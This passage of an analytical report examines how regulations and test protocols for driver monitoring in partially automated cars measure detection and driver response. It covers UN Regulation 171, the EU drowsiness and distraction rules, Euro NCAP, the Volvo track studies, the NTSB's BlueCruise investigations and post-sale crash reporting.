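3. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is at least 7. If a driver reaches level 8 and gets no warning, this normally counts as a miss.
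4. The manufacturer works out the share of drowsy episodes that the system detected for each person, and then averages these shares.

The average must be above 40 per cent, or the manufacturer must show that the lower end of a 90 per cent confidence interval is above 20 per cent. For tests on an open road, these thresholds are 35 and 17.5 per cent.

A system can therefore pass while missing more than half of the drowsy episodes. The Commission said it had set a "realistic and attainable" level because the technology was still fairly immature. The sample is also small. If each of 10 people in a simulator has one drowsy episode, the system needs to detect 5 of them. A system with a true detection rate of 30 per cent would pass about 15 per cent of the time.

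The scoring also makes it easier for the system to pass. A warning at level 7 counts as a success, but a missing one doesn't count as a failure. If a driver's ratings go from 6 to 8 and back to 7 without a warning, the manufacturer can treat the episode as an outlier instead of a miss. The acceptance criteria also set no limit on false warnings, although the rule requires the system to be designed to minimise errors.

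The technical service reviews the results and may examine the raw data, including data the manufacturer left out. It also runs at least one test that the manufacturer designed to produce a warning. If the test produces no warning, the service may repeat it up to twice.

These tests measure only whether the system detects drowsiness. The rule recommends muting the warnings during the study because a sound could wake participants before their next rating. This is sensible for measuring detection, but it means the study can't show whether drowsy drivers would respond to the warnings.

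The method also fits partial automation poorly. The rule recommends detecting drowsiness from how people steer, such as fewer small corrections and more large ones, or from how much the car wanders within its lane. These signs mostly disappear when the car steers itself. A manufacturer that wants to use its drowsiness results as evidence under Regulation 171 should have to show that they still hold with the assistance switched on.

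In March 2026, WP.29's parties voted 35 to none to adopt a worldwide version of the rule as UN Regulation No. 182. The proposal was based on the EU regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

### The distraction rule

The EU uses a much simpler test for distraction warnings, set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), which became part of Regulation 2023/2590. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, the rule covers all new vehicles in the relevant classes from 7 July 2026.

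The system must warn the driver when they look down into a defined area of the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. To check this, a test driver looks at points in up to 14 zones, including both knees, the lap, the glove box, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. The manufacturer proposes the exact points. The test driver looks at each point once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, each time until the warning comes or is at least 3 seconds overdue.

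The rule requires only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask, beard or moustache. These are close to ideal conditions for a camera. The manufacturer must separately provide evidence from repeated tests with human drivers, and show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. But the rule sets no minimum number of people for those tests and no required detection rate.

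Testers allow an extra half-second for measurement error. If the system misses a glance, they test that point up to twice more, and the car fails only if the system misses all three times. If there are 28 measurements (14 zones at two speeds) and a system misses one glance in five at random, the chance of three misses in a row at any one point is 0.8 per cent, and the system passes the whole test about 80 per cent of the time (0.992²⁸). The procedure is better at finding a blind spot. If the camera never detects a driver looking at their left knee, the system will miss all three times and the car will fail.

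This test also covers only detection. The driver is told to keep staring until the warning, so the result doesn't show how soon a distracted person would look up.

The rule lets the car switch off its distraction warning while a system that steers and controls speed is active, if that system has its own "appropriate" driver monitoring. Regulation 171's open-ended test can therefore replace the prescribed one when partial automation starts. Above 50 km/h, a driver who looks at their lap gets a warning after 3.5 seconds when steering for themselves, but may not get one for 5 seconds when the system is on. However, Regulation 171 covers more directions of gaze, including turning to look out of a side window for no good reason.

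The annexes don't define "appropriate" monitoring, and this matters most for cars whose lane keeping is approved under Regulation 79. If an authority accepted a steering-wheel sensor as appropriate, switching on lane keeping and cruise control could turn off the only check on the driver's eyes.

This rule now has a UN version, Regulation No. 183. The parties adopted it at the same March session, again by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

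### Euro NCAP's protocol

Euro NCAP tests new cars and publishes safety ratings for buyers. It can't stop a car from being sold, but manufacturers care about its ratings. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring and is more explicit than Regulation 171 about which people a camera has to work for.

The manufacturer must show in a dossier that the system works for men and women from 16–18 to 80 years old, across a wide range of heights and all six types on a standard scale of skin colour. The system must also work with eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, face masks and long beards. It may stop working if the driver wears sunglasses that block most of the light the camera uses, but the car must alert the driver within 10 seconds.

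The protocol also distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head may miss lizard movements. The protocol awards separate points for detecting a single glance of 3 to 4 seconds, repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and phone use. Regulation 171 leaves the limit on repeated glances to the manufacturer.

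Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) explains how laboratories check the dossier. A test driver acts out the glances while wearing a randomly chosen accessory. For each type of movement, the laboratory tests at least half of the places where the manufacturer says the system can detect a distracted driver's gaze. For a single long glance, the warning time may differ from the declared time by about 0.2 seconds.

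Random selection gives manufacturers a reason to be honest, but it can miss a weakness. For example, one group of head movements has five gaze locations, and the laboratory would test three of them. If the system fails at exactly one of the five, the laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of testing that location.

Euro NCAP also tests how the car responds after it detects a distracted or unresponsive driver. It gives points if the car makes its collision warnings or automatic braking more sensitive while the driver looks away, which protects the driver even if they don't react to the distraction warning. To simulate an unresponsive driver, the tester stares at their lap for at least 14 seconds, or closes their eyes for at least 13, and keeps going until the car has finished its emergency manoeuvre. This test doesn't measure how many real drivers would have reacted to the warnings.

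The laboratory also drives each car on public roads and notes irrelevant warnings. Euro NCAP may withhold points for a feature that drivers are likely to find seriously annoying. This helps balance the detection tests, since a system that warns constantly would do well on those.

Testers normally do the driver monitoring spot checks without adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Euro NCAP grades partial automation separately under its *Assisted Driving* protocol, which has its own section on monitoring. A car with an assisted driving system must score at least 50 per cent in that grading for both driver monitoring and cooperation with the driver before it can earn any of the 25 points.

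### How the methods compare

| | People required | Measure | Pass mark | Tests detection or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171, original version | No number given | Scenarios agreed with the authority | Time limits for warnings, but no detection rate | Detection and the car's reaction; a study of drivers' responses is optional |
| EU drowsiness rule | At least 10 participants | Share of drowsy episodes detected | Average above 40 per cent, or lower bound above 20 per cent | Detection |
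| EU distraction rule | At least 1 test driver | Warning after looking at set points | No point missed three times in a row | Detection |
| Euro NCAP | Test driver, plus a dossier covering many kinds of driver | Timing of warnings and changes in the car's behaviour | Points for each type of distraction or impairment | Detection and the car's reaction |

None of the four requires a study of how ordinary drivers respond to warnings. The drowsiness rule is the closest model for such a study because it requires human participants, independence from the developers and a statistical threshold. A version for partial automation could leave the warnings on, distract participants with a realistic task, and measure how long they take to look up and regain control.

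The main objection to a published test method would be cost, especially if every software update needed a new study. Accepting results from another vehicle when the manufacturer can show that the systems are technically similar, as the drowsiness rule does, would partly address this. Manufacturers could also treat a low pass mark, such as the 40 per cent for drowsiness, as a target. But a published method would let authorities compare different manufacturers' evidence, and they could raise the pass mark as the systems improve.

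## Evidence on whether monitored drivers respond in time

Driver monitoring can prevent a crash only if the car detects that the driver has looked away, a warning gets the driver to look back at the road, and the driver then responds to the hazard in time. A tester can check detection by looking down until the car gives a warning, but researchers have to expose ordinary drivers to an unexpected hazard to test whether they avoid a crash. In the best-known experiment of this kind, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle even though they were looking at it.

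### The Volvo test-track study

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The central result comes from 76 of them, who each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 near Gothenburg for half an hour while it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was simulating the automation, which made it highly reliable.

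The researchers told participants to supervise continuously and gave examples of things the car couldn't handle, including objects in the lane. During the drive, a test leader watched each driver on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. This monitoring was arguably better than what most cars offer, because a person judged where the driver was looking.

Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and the driver had about 3 seconds to avoid the obstacle. A driver who reacted within 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² could have stopped in 56 metres, but most of those who avoided the obstacle steered round it. It had also been briefly visible from the top of a crest, about 11 seconds before the drivers reached it.

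Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the video for *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Crash rates varied sharply with how much drivers trusted the car to handle the situation, but hardly differed between the groups the researchers set up.

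| Drivers | Crashed | Total | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to hold the wheel | 9 | 30 | 30% |
| Could let go of the wheel | 12 | 46 | 26% |
| Met an inflatable car | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| Met a garbage bag | 13 | 46 | 28% |
| Reported high trust | 21 | 46 | 46% |
| Reported medium trust | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Reported low trust | 0 | 26 | 0% |

Almost everyone who crashed had watched the obstacle and said afterwards, in interviews and questionnaires, that they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel is not enough. They advised designers either to stop relying on the driver or to make it unmistakable that the car needs an active driver.

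The link with trust is less certain than the table suggests, because the drivers rated their trust only after the event, when those who had hit the obstacle had a reason to say they trusted the car. The setting may also have raised the crash rate. There was no other traffic, the obstacle was soft and a researcher sat in the back, so some drivers may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. The result is good evidence that people can watch a hazard and fail to act, but it is not a reliable measure of how often this happens on real roads.

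Regulation 171 also reduces the number of situations in which this failure would matter. In one of its tests, a vehicle swerves to reveal a stationary one, and the car has to cope without the driver's help. The driver remains the safeguard when the sensors miss an object, such as debris, or when the speed is higher than the car can handle.

### Signs of trouble before the emergency

A camera that checked the drivers' gaze in the last few seconds would have found almost nothing wrong. The preceding half-hour was more revealing. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the complete drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing:

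- looking at the road ahead relatively little
- staring at the centre of the road, with little movement of the eyes
- responding slowly to attention reminders

The first pattern was the most common. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed showed it.

This supports more ambitious monitoring, in which the car assesses the driver over many minutes and acts before an emergency. The car could warn such drivers sooner, slow down, or switch off the assistance. Regulation 171 has moved some way in this direction. The blank-stare check in the 01 series looks for the second pattern, though only while the car is withholding hands-on requests. The stricter lockout in the same series penalises responses only if they are slow enough for the warning to escalate.

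The researchers developed their prediction method on a small group of drivers from a single set of experiments, who had all faced the same kind of event. The pattern that separated the drivers who crashed from the others may be less accurate for new drivers and different hazards.

### Whether holding the wheel helps

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which regulators have long treated as a safeguard, made no measurable difference on the Volvo track. In the experiment that compared the two conditions directly, drivers who had to hold the wheel began steering a median of 1.3 seconds before they reached the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers who could let go, a difference well within what chance could produce.

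Pipkorn and colleagues concluded that drivers' response did not depend on the hands-on requirement, but the crash counts support only a weaker claim. The gap between 9 crashes in 30 and 12 in 46 is 4 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a crash rate about 17 points lower with hands on the wheel to one 25 points higher. A requirement that prevented half the crashes could have gone undetected in a sample of this size.

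When an obstacle is straight ahead, the driver's hands also have little to do until the driver decides to act. But if the car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex before understanding what has happened. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. With this rule in place, more drivers intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without an alert. The direct control alert in Regulation 171 is similar, since a driver who keeps ignoring requests to look up must take over the steering.

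*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared hands-off supervision with manual driving in three hazards that developed into real conflicts. With the automation on, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer in time to a collision. Most people driving manually acted before they had to, while those supervising the automation tended to react once the hazard had developed.

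The researchers found only one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, and they suspected it was a false positive. This fits the Volvo result, in which the delay came mainly between seeing the hazard and acting on it. But because the simulator study used manual driving as the comparison, it can't separate the effect of free hands on the delay from that of the automation.

Taking their hands off the wheel may also change where drivers look. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a 2025 paper on warnings in hands-on Level 2 cars, cites earlier research in which hands-off drivers spread their gaze more widely, looked less at the centre of the road and made fewer glances to areas that mattered for safety. A camera would detect these changes only when drivers looked outside the areas the manufacturer counts as relevant.

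Mütze, the European Transport Safety Council's automation expert, argued for the council in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that regulators should prohibit both functions in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe. Holding the wheel didn't protect drivers on the Volvo track, which weakens the case for hands-on supervision. But 26 per cent of the drivers who were free to let go also crashed, so the result doesn't show that hands-off supervision is safe.

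### What the camera missed in two fatal crashes

Two crashes in the United States in early 2024 each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, which monitors the driver with a camera. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't impose rules, examined both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The cars hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact.

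Ford's monitor used a camera on the steering column and warned drivers who looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. A 0.2-second look at the windscreen was enough to restart the count. Regulation 171 uses the same two figures for its basic time limit and its minimum look back at the road.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following navigation directions to a charging station at 120 km/h. The NTSB's analysis gives this sequence for the last 5 seconds:

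| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Infotainment screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Infotainment screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Infotainment screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver watched the road for 1 second out of 5. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each look at the road restarted the count. NTSB investigators estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

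The important safeguard here is the manufacturer's strategy for repeated short glances, which Regulation 171 requires and Ford's system lacked. A shorter limit on single glances wouldn't have solved this. For hands-off driving at 120 km/h, the 01 series of the regulation requires a warning after 3.7 seconds, and all of these glances were less than half that long.

Some strategies would have helped more than others. The 5-second allowance described earlier refills while the driver looks at the road. The car issued an eyes-off-road alert 8 seconds before the crash, so the allowance would have been empty by then. If the driver had then watched the road for 3 seconds before returning to the screen, the allowance would have run out again 0.4 seconds before the impact, or 13 metres at his speed, which is too late to help.

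Euro NCAP's criterion for repeated glances, 10 seconds in any 30, is stricter because the driver must look ahead for 2 seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded that total, so a system built to this criterion would probably have warned him sooner, unless he looked ahead for 2 seconds at some point.

The crash in Philadelphia exposed a different weakness, in how the monitor classified the driver's gaze. For the last 5 seconds before the crash, it recorded that she was looking towards the windscreen. A picture from the same camera showed her holding a rectangular object, which investigators worked out was at the top of the steering wheel. When they recreated her position in an identical car and asked a test driver to look at a phone held there, the monitor consistently classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver,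 and could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and was driving at about 72 mph (116 km/h) in a 45 mph work zone, so better monitoring might not have saved the two people who died. Ford's monitor wasn't designed to detect impairment. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, the company said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism that a system working as designed could treat distracted drivers as attentive.

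The NTSB recommended that the American regulator, NHTSA, require better monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation. At a minimum, the systems should:

- warn drivers about short glances that add up over a longer period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it
- time the first and later warnings to keep the eyes off the road as briefly as possible

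It made the same three recommendations to Ford for its new vehicles. The third goes further than Regulation 171, which sets only the latest permitted times.

The two crashes show that this monitor could miss distracted drivers in two ordinary situations, using a navigation screen and holding a phone. Both failures came from the design, so they should recur whenever drivers behave the same way in a car with the same software. Two crashes are too few to show how often the monitor missed distracted drivers.

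### Cameras compared with steering sensors

Even this flawed camera detected the San Antonio driver's two longest looks away and issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. A steering torque sensor can't detect where a driver is looking, and it might have recorded nothing unusual if he had been resting a hand on the wheel.

The NTSB's earlier investigations involved cars that relied on steering torque alone to monitor drivers. In one case, the driver was playing a game on his phone before a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. After such cases, the agency urged six carmakers to find a more effective way to check that drivers were engaged. It considers Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor an improvement on torque alone.

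The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, rates the safeguards in partial automation systems. It tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding an object like a phone, and whether a weight on the wheel can defeat the hands-on check. In its first round, in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The ratings show that many manufacturers left out safeguards that others had already built, but they are based on design and don't measure how many crashes the safeguards prevent.

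Steering sensors also produce many false warnings. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied drivers of 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars, which then used steering torque to monitor drivers. Among the cases with clear enough video, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before 52 per cent of the alerts that ended at the first stage, and at the start of eight of the nine alert sequences that ended in a lockout.

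These warnings also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time in the 10 seconds before a first-stage alert, but only 56 per cent during it, mostly because they looked at the centre screen, where the message appeared. Afterwards the share returned to 74 per cent, close to where it had started. The alert therefore checked one sign of engagement while temporarily reducing another. A warning from a camera-based system can have the same effect if it appears on a screen away from the road, which favours using sounds, vibrations or displays near the driver's line of sight.

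### How drivers adapt to warnings

The same study is among the most detailed on whether warnings change behaviour. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent the Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation and followed them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles (19,600 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every 5 kilometres.

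The warnings worked in the short term. About 98 per cent of them ended at the first stage, a small picture and a flashing light, before the car made any sound. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel when an alert began took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back. However, some responses were weak evidence that the driver was paying attention. In 3 per cent of alerts the driver moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body, and in 14 per cent they turned a scroll button, which the system also accepted.

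Those 2.6 seconds also matter for hands-off driving, because a manufacturer using the 01 series may assume that a driver responds to a direct control alert in as little as 1 second. The Tesla drivers were responding to a mild visual reminder, so they would presumably have moved faster in an emergency. But the drifting car in the earlier example reaches the lane marking after 1.6 seconds, when the average Tesla driver would still have had both hands off the wheel.

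Over the month, the pattern of warnings changed:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned the system's timing. They were distracted more often over the month but usually responded before the car escalated its alerts. They put their hands back on the wheel no faster at the end of the month than at the beginning, but took them off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points.

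Mueller and colleagues think this adaptation is also a reason for optimism, because if drivers learn to avoid escalation, stricter safeguards could teach them to stay attentive. Long periods of disengagement, which are probably the most dangerous, became rarer. The warnings may have replaced a few long lapses with many short ones, which would be an improvement if risk rises steeply with the length of a lapse. The study measured alerts and the behaviour around them, so it can't show whether the drivers became safer overall.

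The lockouts are harder to interpret. Four of the 14 drivers had 16 lockouts between them, and one driver had 12 of those, so the decline from nine in the first week to one in the fourth mostly reflects that driver. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes of a lockout, which suggests that they either hadn't understood the message or hoped the lockout wouldn't last.

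The study also had no comparison group driving without alerts, so some of the change could have come from drivers getting used to a new car. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and a month may be too short for habits to settle. There is strong evidence that warnings produce a quick response in this one system, but only weak evidence that warnings keep drivers engaged for long, and much of the evidence suggests they do not.

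IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a similar problem in another car. In a month-long study of three groups of people using Volvo's Pilot Assist, one group was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time the system was on, with little change over the month. The technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups, but that doesn't prove it caused all of it, since people may switch it on when they want to do something else.

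Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could take account of how often it had warned the driver during the trip, how far those warnings had escalated and what the driver did afterwards. The 01 series' lockout for repeated ordinary requests is a basic version of this, but the manufacturer chooses how many requests trigger it. At one alert every 5 kilometres, a high threshold would give drivers like these many chances to learn how many requests they can receive without being locked out.

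### From looking up to avoiding the crash

The last alert in San Antonio came 8 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 270 metres from the stationary Honda. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² would have needed 130 metres to stop. The driver must have looked up after the alert, since the monitor recorded him glancing at the road, but he then looked back at the screen. Another car ahead of him swerved round the Honda moments before the crash, so it may have blocked his view for part of those 8 seconds, much as the lead vehicle did on the Volvo track.

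The warning worked as designed, but the crash still happened. This is a single case, but it shows why the number of drivers who respond to a warning can't be used as a measure of how many avoid a collision. A 0.4-second look can meet a monitoring system's criteria without giving the driver time to recognise that a vehicle ahead isn't moving.

The Ford driver may also have misunderstood what the car would do. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, because it might otherwise brake for signs or bridges it mistook for cars. Ford also told investigators that it wouldn't expect current automatic emergency braking to react in such conditions. The driver was therefore the only safeguard, but he had little reason to know this. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but doesn't mention that it ignores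 stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

In all its previous investigations of partial automation crashes, the NTSB found that inattention or distraction from overreliance was part of the probable cause. These findings explain well how overreliance leads to crashes, but they can't show how often it does, because investigators study crashes and rarely see the cases in which a warning made the driver look up and brake. The NTSB also believes that American crash reports for these cars are incomplete.

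There is still a fair case for monitoring. On the Volvo track, reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, and almost three-quarters of those drivers avoided an obstacle that the car had ignored. Nobody has shown that drivers would supervise the car as well without monitoring. The lane-drift experiment suggests that a well-designed response to inattention improves the outcome of some failures. The NTSB found serious faults in Ford's monitor, but it asked for better monitoring and did not ask regulators to abandon it.

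Monitoring could also prevent crashes that have nothing to do with automation. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* reports that distraction and drowsiness contribute to four in ten serious injury crashes. The university's researchers calculated that monitoring to Euro NCAP's standard would be worth far more than it costs, even with conservative assumptions about how well it works. But the calculation assumes a level of effectiveness, and the potential benefit is more plausible for drivers steering their own cars, who usually need only to look up. A driver supervising automation must also realise that the car isn't going to act.

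Steering design may help keep drivers involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose partial automation stays on when they make small steering corrections were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-off when most people would feel uneasy. Survey answers are weak evidence of behaviour, and because owners choose their cars, the difference may partly reflect who buys each system. But if the finding holds up, cars could keep drivers involved by letting them steer along with the automation, and would depend less on detecting inattention.

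Results from cars that meet Regulation 171 would be more useful to European regulators than any of this evidence. In 2024 the UK's Department for Transport commissioned a research review to inform its policy on these systems. The review, NatCen's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, cautions against relying too heavily on studies of existing Level 2 cars. Stricter monitoring in newer systems could make drivers more attentive, but drivers could also become less attentive because these systems do more of the driving.

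The Joint Research Centre's work for the UN task force provides some initial evidence. According to UNECE records, its study of monitoring dates from May 2025 and its results on controllability and drivers' reactions from July, some months before the proposal for the 02 series. The centre also tested assisted lane changes in live traffic in the United States, with the Tennessee Department of Transportation and Vanderbilt University. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) compares the cars' behaviour with the requirements of Regulation 171 and notes that there were still few studies of how drivers interact with assisted lane changes. Less than a year later, WP.29 voted to let cars start those manoeuvres themselves while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

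## Reporting and correction after approval

Paragraph 7 of UNECE Regulation 171 requires a manufacturer to monitor its system after sale, tell the approval authority about serious crashes and send it figures at least once a year. These requirements could in time produce evidence from cars on ordinary roads.

### Which crashes the manufacturer must report

A crash is a "safety-critical occurrence" if the system was in "on" mode at the time and at least one of these things happened:

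- a person needed medical assistance for an injury
- an airbag or a similar safety device went off, such as a bonnet that lifts to protect a pedestrian

"On" mode includes stand-by, so a crash can count even if the system wasn't steering.

The manufacturer must also report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 5 seconds before it. Otherwise a crash could go unreported if the driver or the car switched the system off just before impact. Read strictly, the definition covers only crashes with the system on at impact, which would make the 5-second window pointless, so the drafters presumably meant the window to widen the definition.

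Five seconds is short compared with the warning sequence. Suppose a driver ignores warnings for 12 seconds, switches the system off and hits a barrier 6 seconds later. The inattention may well have contributed, but the manufacturer wouldn't have to report the crash.

The reporting duty covers only crashes, so a manufacturer doesn't have to report a near miss or a driver who sleeps for 10 kilometres without hitting anything. The duty is also limited to crashes that the manufacturer "becomes aware of". A connected car can report an airbag deployment automatically, but the manufacturer may never learn that a car knocked over a cyclist if the collision didn't set off any device.

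### From the first notice to a remedy

After a reportable crash, the procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer notifies the authority "as soon as practical". This notice may give only basic facts, such as the place, time and type of crash.
2. The manufacturer investigates whether the crash was related to the system's operation and sends the authority its findings.
3. If the system's operation was likely one of the causes, the manufacturer also reports any changes it intends to make to the design.
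4. If the system needs remedial action, the authority informs all the other approval authorities.

The regulation sets no deadline in days for any of this. An authority that learns of a crash from another source may ask the manufacturer for information.

Much depends on what the manufacturer decides caused the crash. Because the driver is always legally responsible, a manufacturer can easily attribute a crash to the driver alone. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's monitor recorded that the driver was looking towards the windscreen when she was probably looking at a phone. A manufacturer might conclude from such a record that the system had worked as designed. Driver monitoring is part of the system, so a failure to warn should count as a possible cause. However, paragraph 7 doesn't mention monitoring failures or require anyone to review images of the driver.

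### The yearly report

The original version of the regulation specifies what the yearly report must contain at a minimum, and most of that required content has little to do with the driver's attention.

| What the manufacturer reports | What it shows about the driver |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical occurrences it knows of | Little, since the count covers crashes of every cause |
| Number of cars with the system, and distance driven with it active or ready on stand-by | Nothing directly, but it lets the authority turn counts into rates |
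| Number of driver unavailability responses | How often the car detected a disengaged driver who then didn't respond to its warnings |
| Number of times the system switched itself off because of a failure, a system limit or another cause | How often the driver may have had to take over, but not whether they were ready |
| Share of distance driven with the set speed above the limit the system had determined | How willing drivers are to speed |

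The list doesn't include the number of eyes-on requests, hands-on requests, direct control alerts or lockouts, or how long drivers take to respond. Cars need to track most of this anyway to run the warning sequence. An authority can ask for more data only if the manufacturer agrees.

These omissions matter because drivers adapt. In the month-long Tesla study, drivers learned to respond just before their alerts escalated, which a count of automatic stops would not have shown.

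The report also leaves out cases in which the driver disengaged but the car did not detect it. A car cannot count these by itself, so estimating their number would require comparing a sample of cabin video with the system's record of the driver's attention.

### What a count of automatic stops can hide

An invented example shows why the number of unavailability responses says so little about attention. Call it a long lapse when a driver looks away and, without a warning, would keep looking away for more than 18 seconds. The number of automatic stops is then

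stops = L × d × n

where L is the number of long lapses, d is the share that the camera detects, and n is the share of warned drivers who don't respond in time. Suppose three fleets each drive 100 million kilometres a year with the system active.

| Invented figures | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lapses | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share the camera detects | 90% | 10% | 90% |
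| Lapses that lead to a warning | 900 | 900 | 8,100 |
| Warned drivers who don't respond | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 90 |
| **Automatic stops** | **90** | **90** | **90** |
| Lapses without a warning | 100 | 8,100 | 900 |

Each of the three manufacturers would report 90 stops, or 0.9 per million kilometres, even though drivers in fleet B have 81 times as many long lapses without a warning as drivers in fleet A.

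Adding the number of warnings to the report would show that fleet C's drivers look away much more than fleet A's. It wouldn't distinguish fleet A from fleet B, because both cars issue 900 warnings. To tell those two apart, the authority needs an independent estimate of the detection rate.

The number of stops can also rise when monitoring improves. If an update let fleet B's cameras detect 90 per cent of long lapses and drivers behaved as before, stops would rise from 90 to 810. An authority that looked only at the count might conclude that the update had made the system worse, or that a manufacturer had improved its system by making the camera less sensitive.

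Fleet B has about one long lapse every 11,000 kilometres, so reviewers checking the detection rate on video would need about 1.1 million kilometres of random footage to find 100 lapses. At 100 km/h, that is 11,000 hours. They could reduce the work by checking shorter glances, which are much more common, or by using separate software to pick out likely lapses. Drivers would also have to accept that strangers might watch footage of them.

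### What the later versions add

GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the 01 series mentions no new reporting duties, but it is too short to rule them out. In September 2024, while the task force was drafting that series, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed changing the reporting requirements. They made another proposal in July 2025, according to the UNECE document list.

The 02 series adds to the yearly table a count of the manoeuvres that the car starts while it detects that the driver is disengaged. But this count also depends on detection, so with a camera like fleet B's it would omit most of the manoeuvres that start while the driver is actually disengaged.

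The reports go to the approval authority, and paragraph 7 doesn't require anyone to publish them or pass them to GRVA. When China and Norway asked GRVA in January 2026 for evidence that the earlier versions were safe, the regulation had been in force for only 16 months. Even the first approved systems would have produced one yearly report by then, or perhaps none, so the reports could hardly have helped.

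Crash recorders could supply some of the missing information. A July 2026 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would require them to keep driver monitoring warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision. Such a record would have included both alerts in the San Antonio crash. In the Philadelphia crash, it would have shown no warning in the last 5 seconds, and an investigator would still have needed the camera image to tell whether the driver was watching the road.

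In May 2026 Germany asked for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after a manufacturer stops producing a model. Its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the yearly reports under Regulation 171 as running only until production ends, although the cars may stay on the road for many more years. Germany also asked what happens to safety duties if the manufacturer goes out of business.

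### How authorities share incidents

Under the original text, an authority must tell the others about a crash only if remedial action is needed. If the manufacturer persuades the authority that the driver was solely to blame, other countries that accept the approval may never hear of the case. Five authorities could each learn of one crash, all five of them similar, and treat it as an isolated event.

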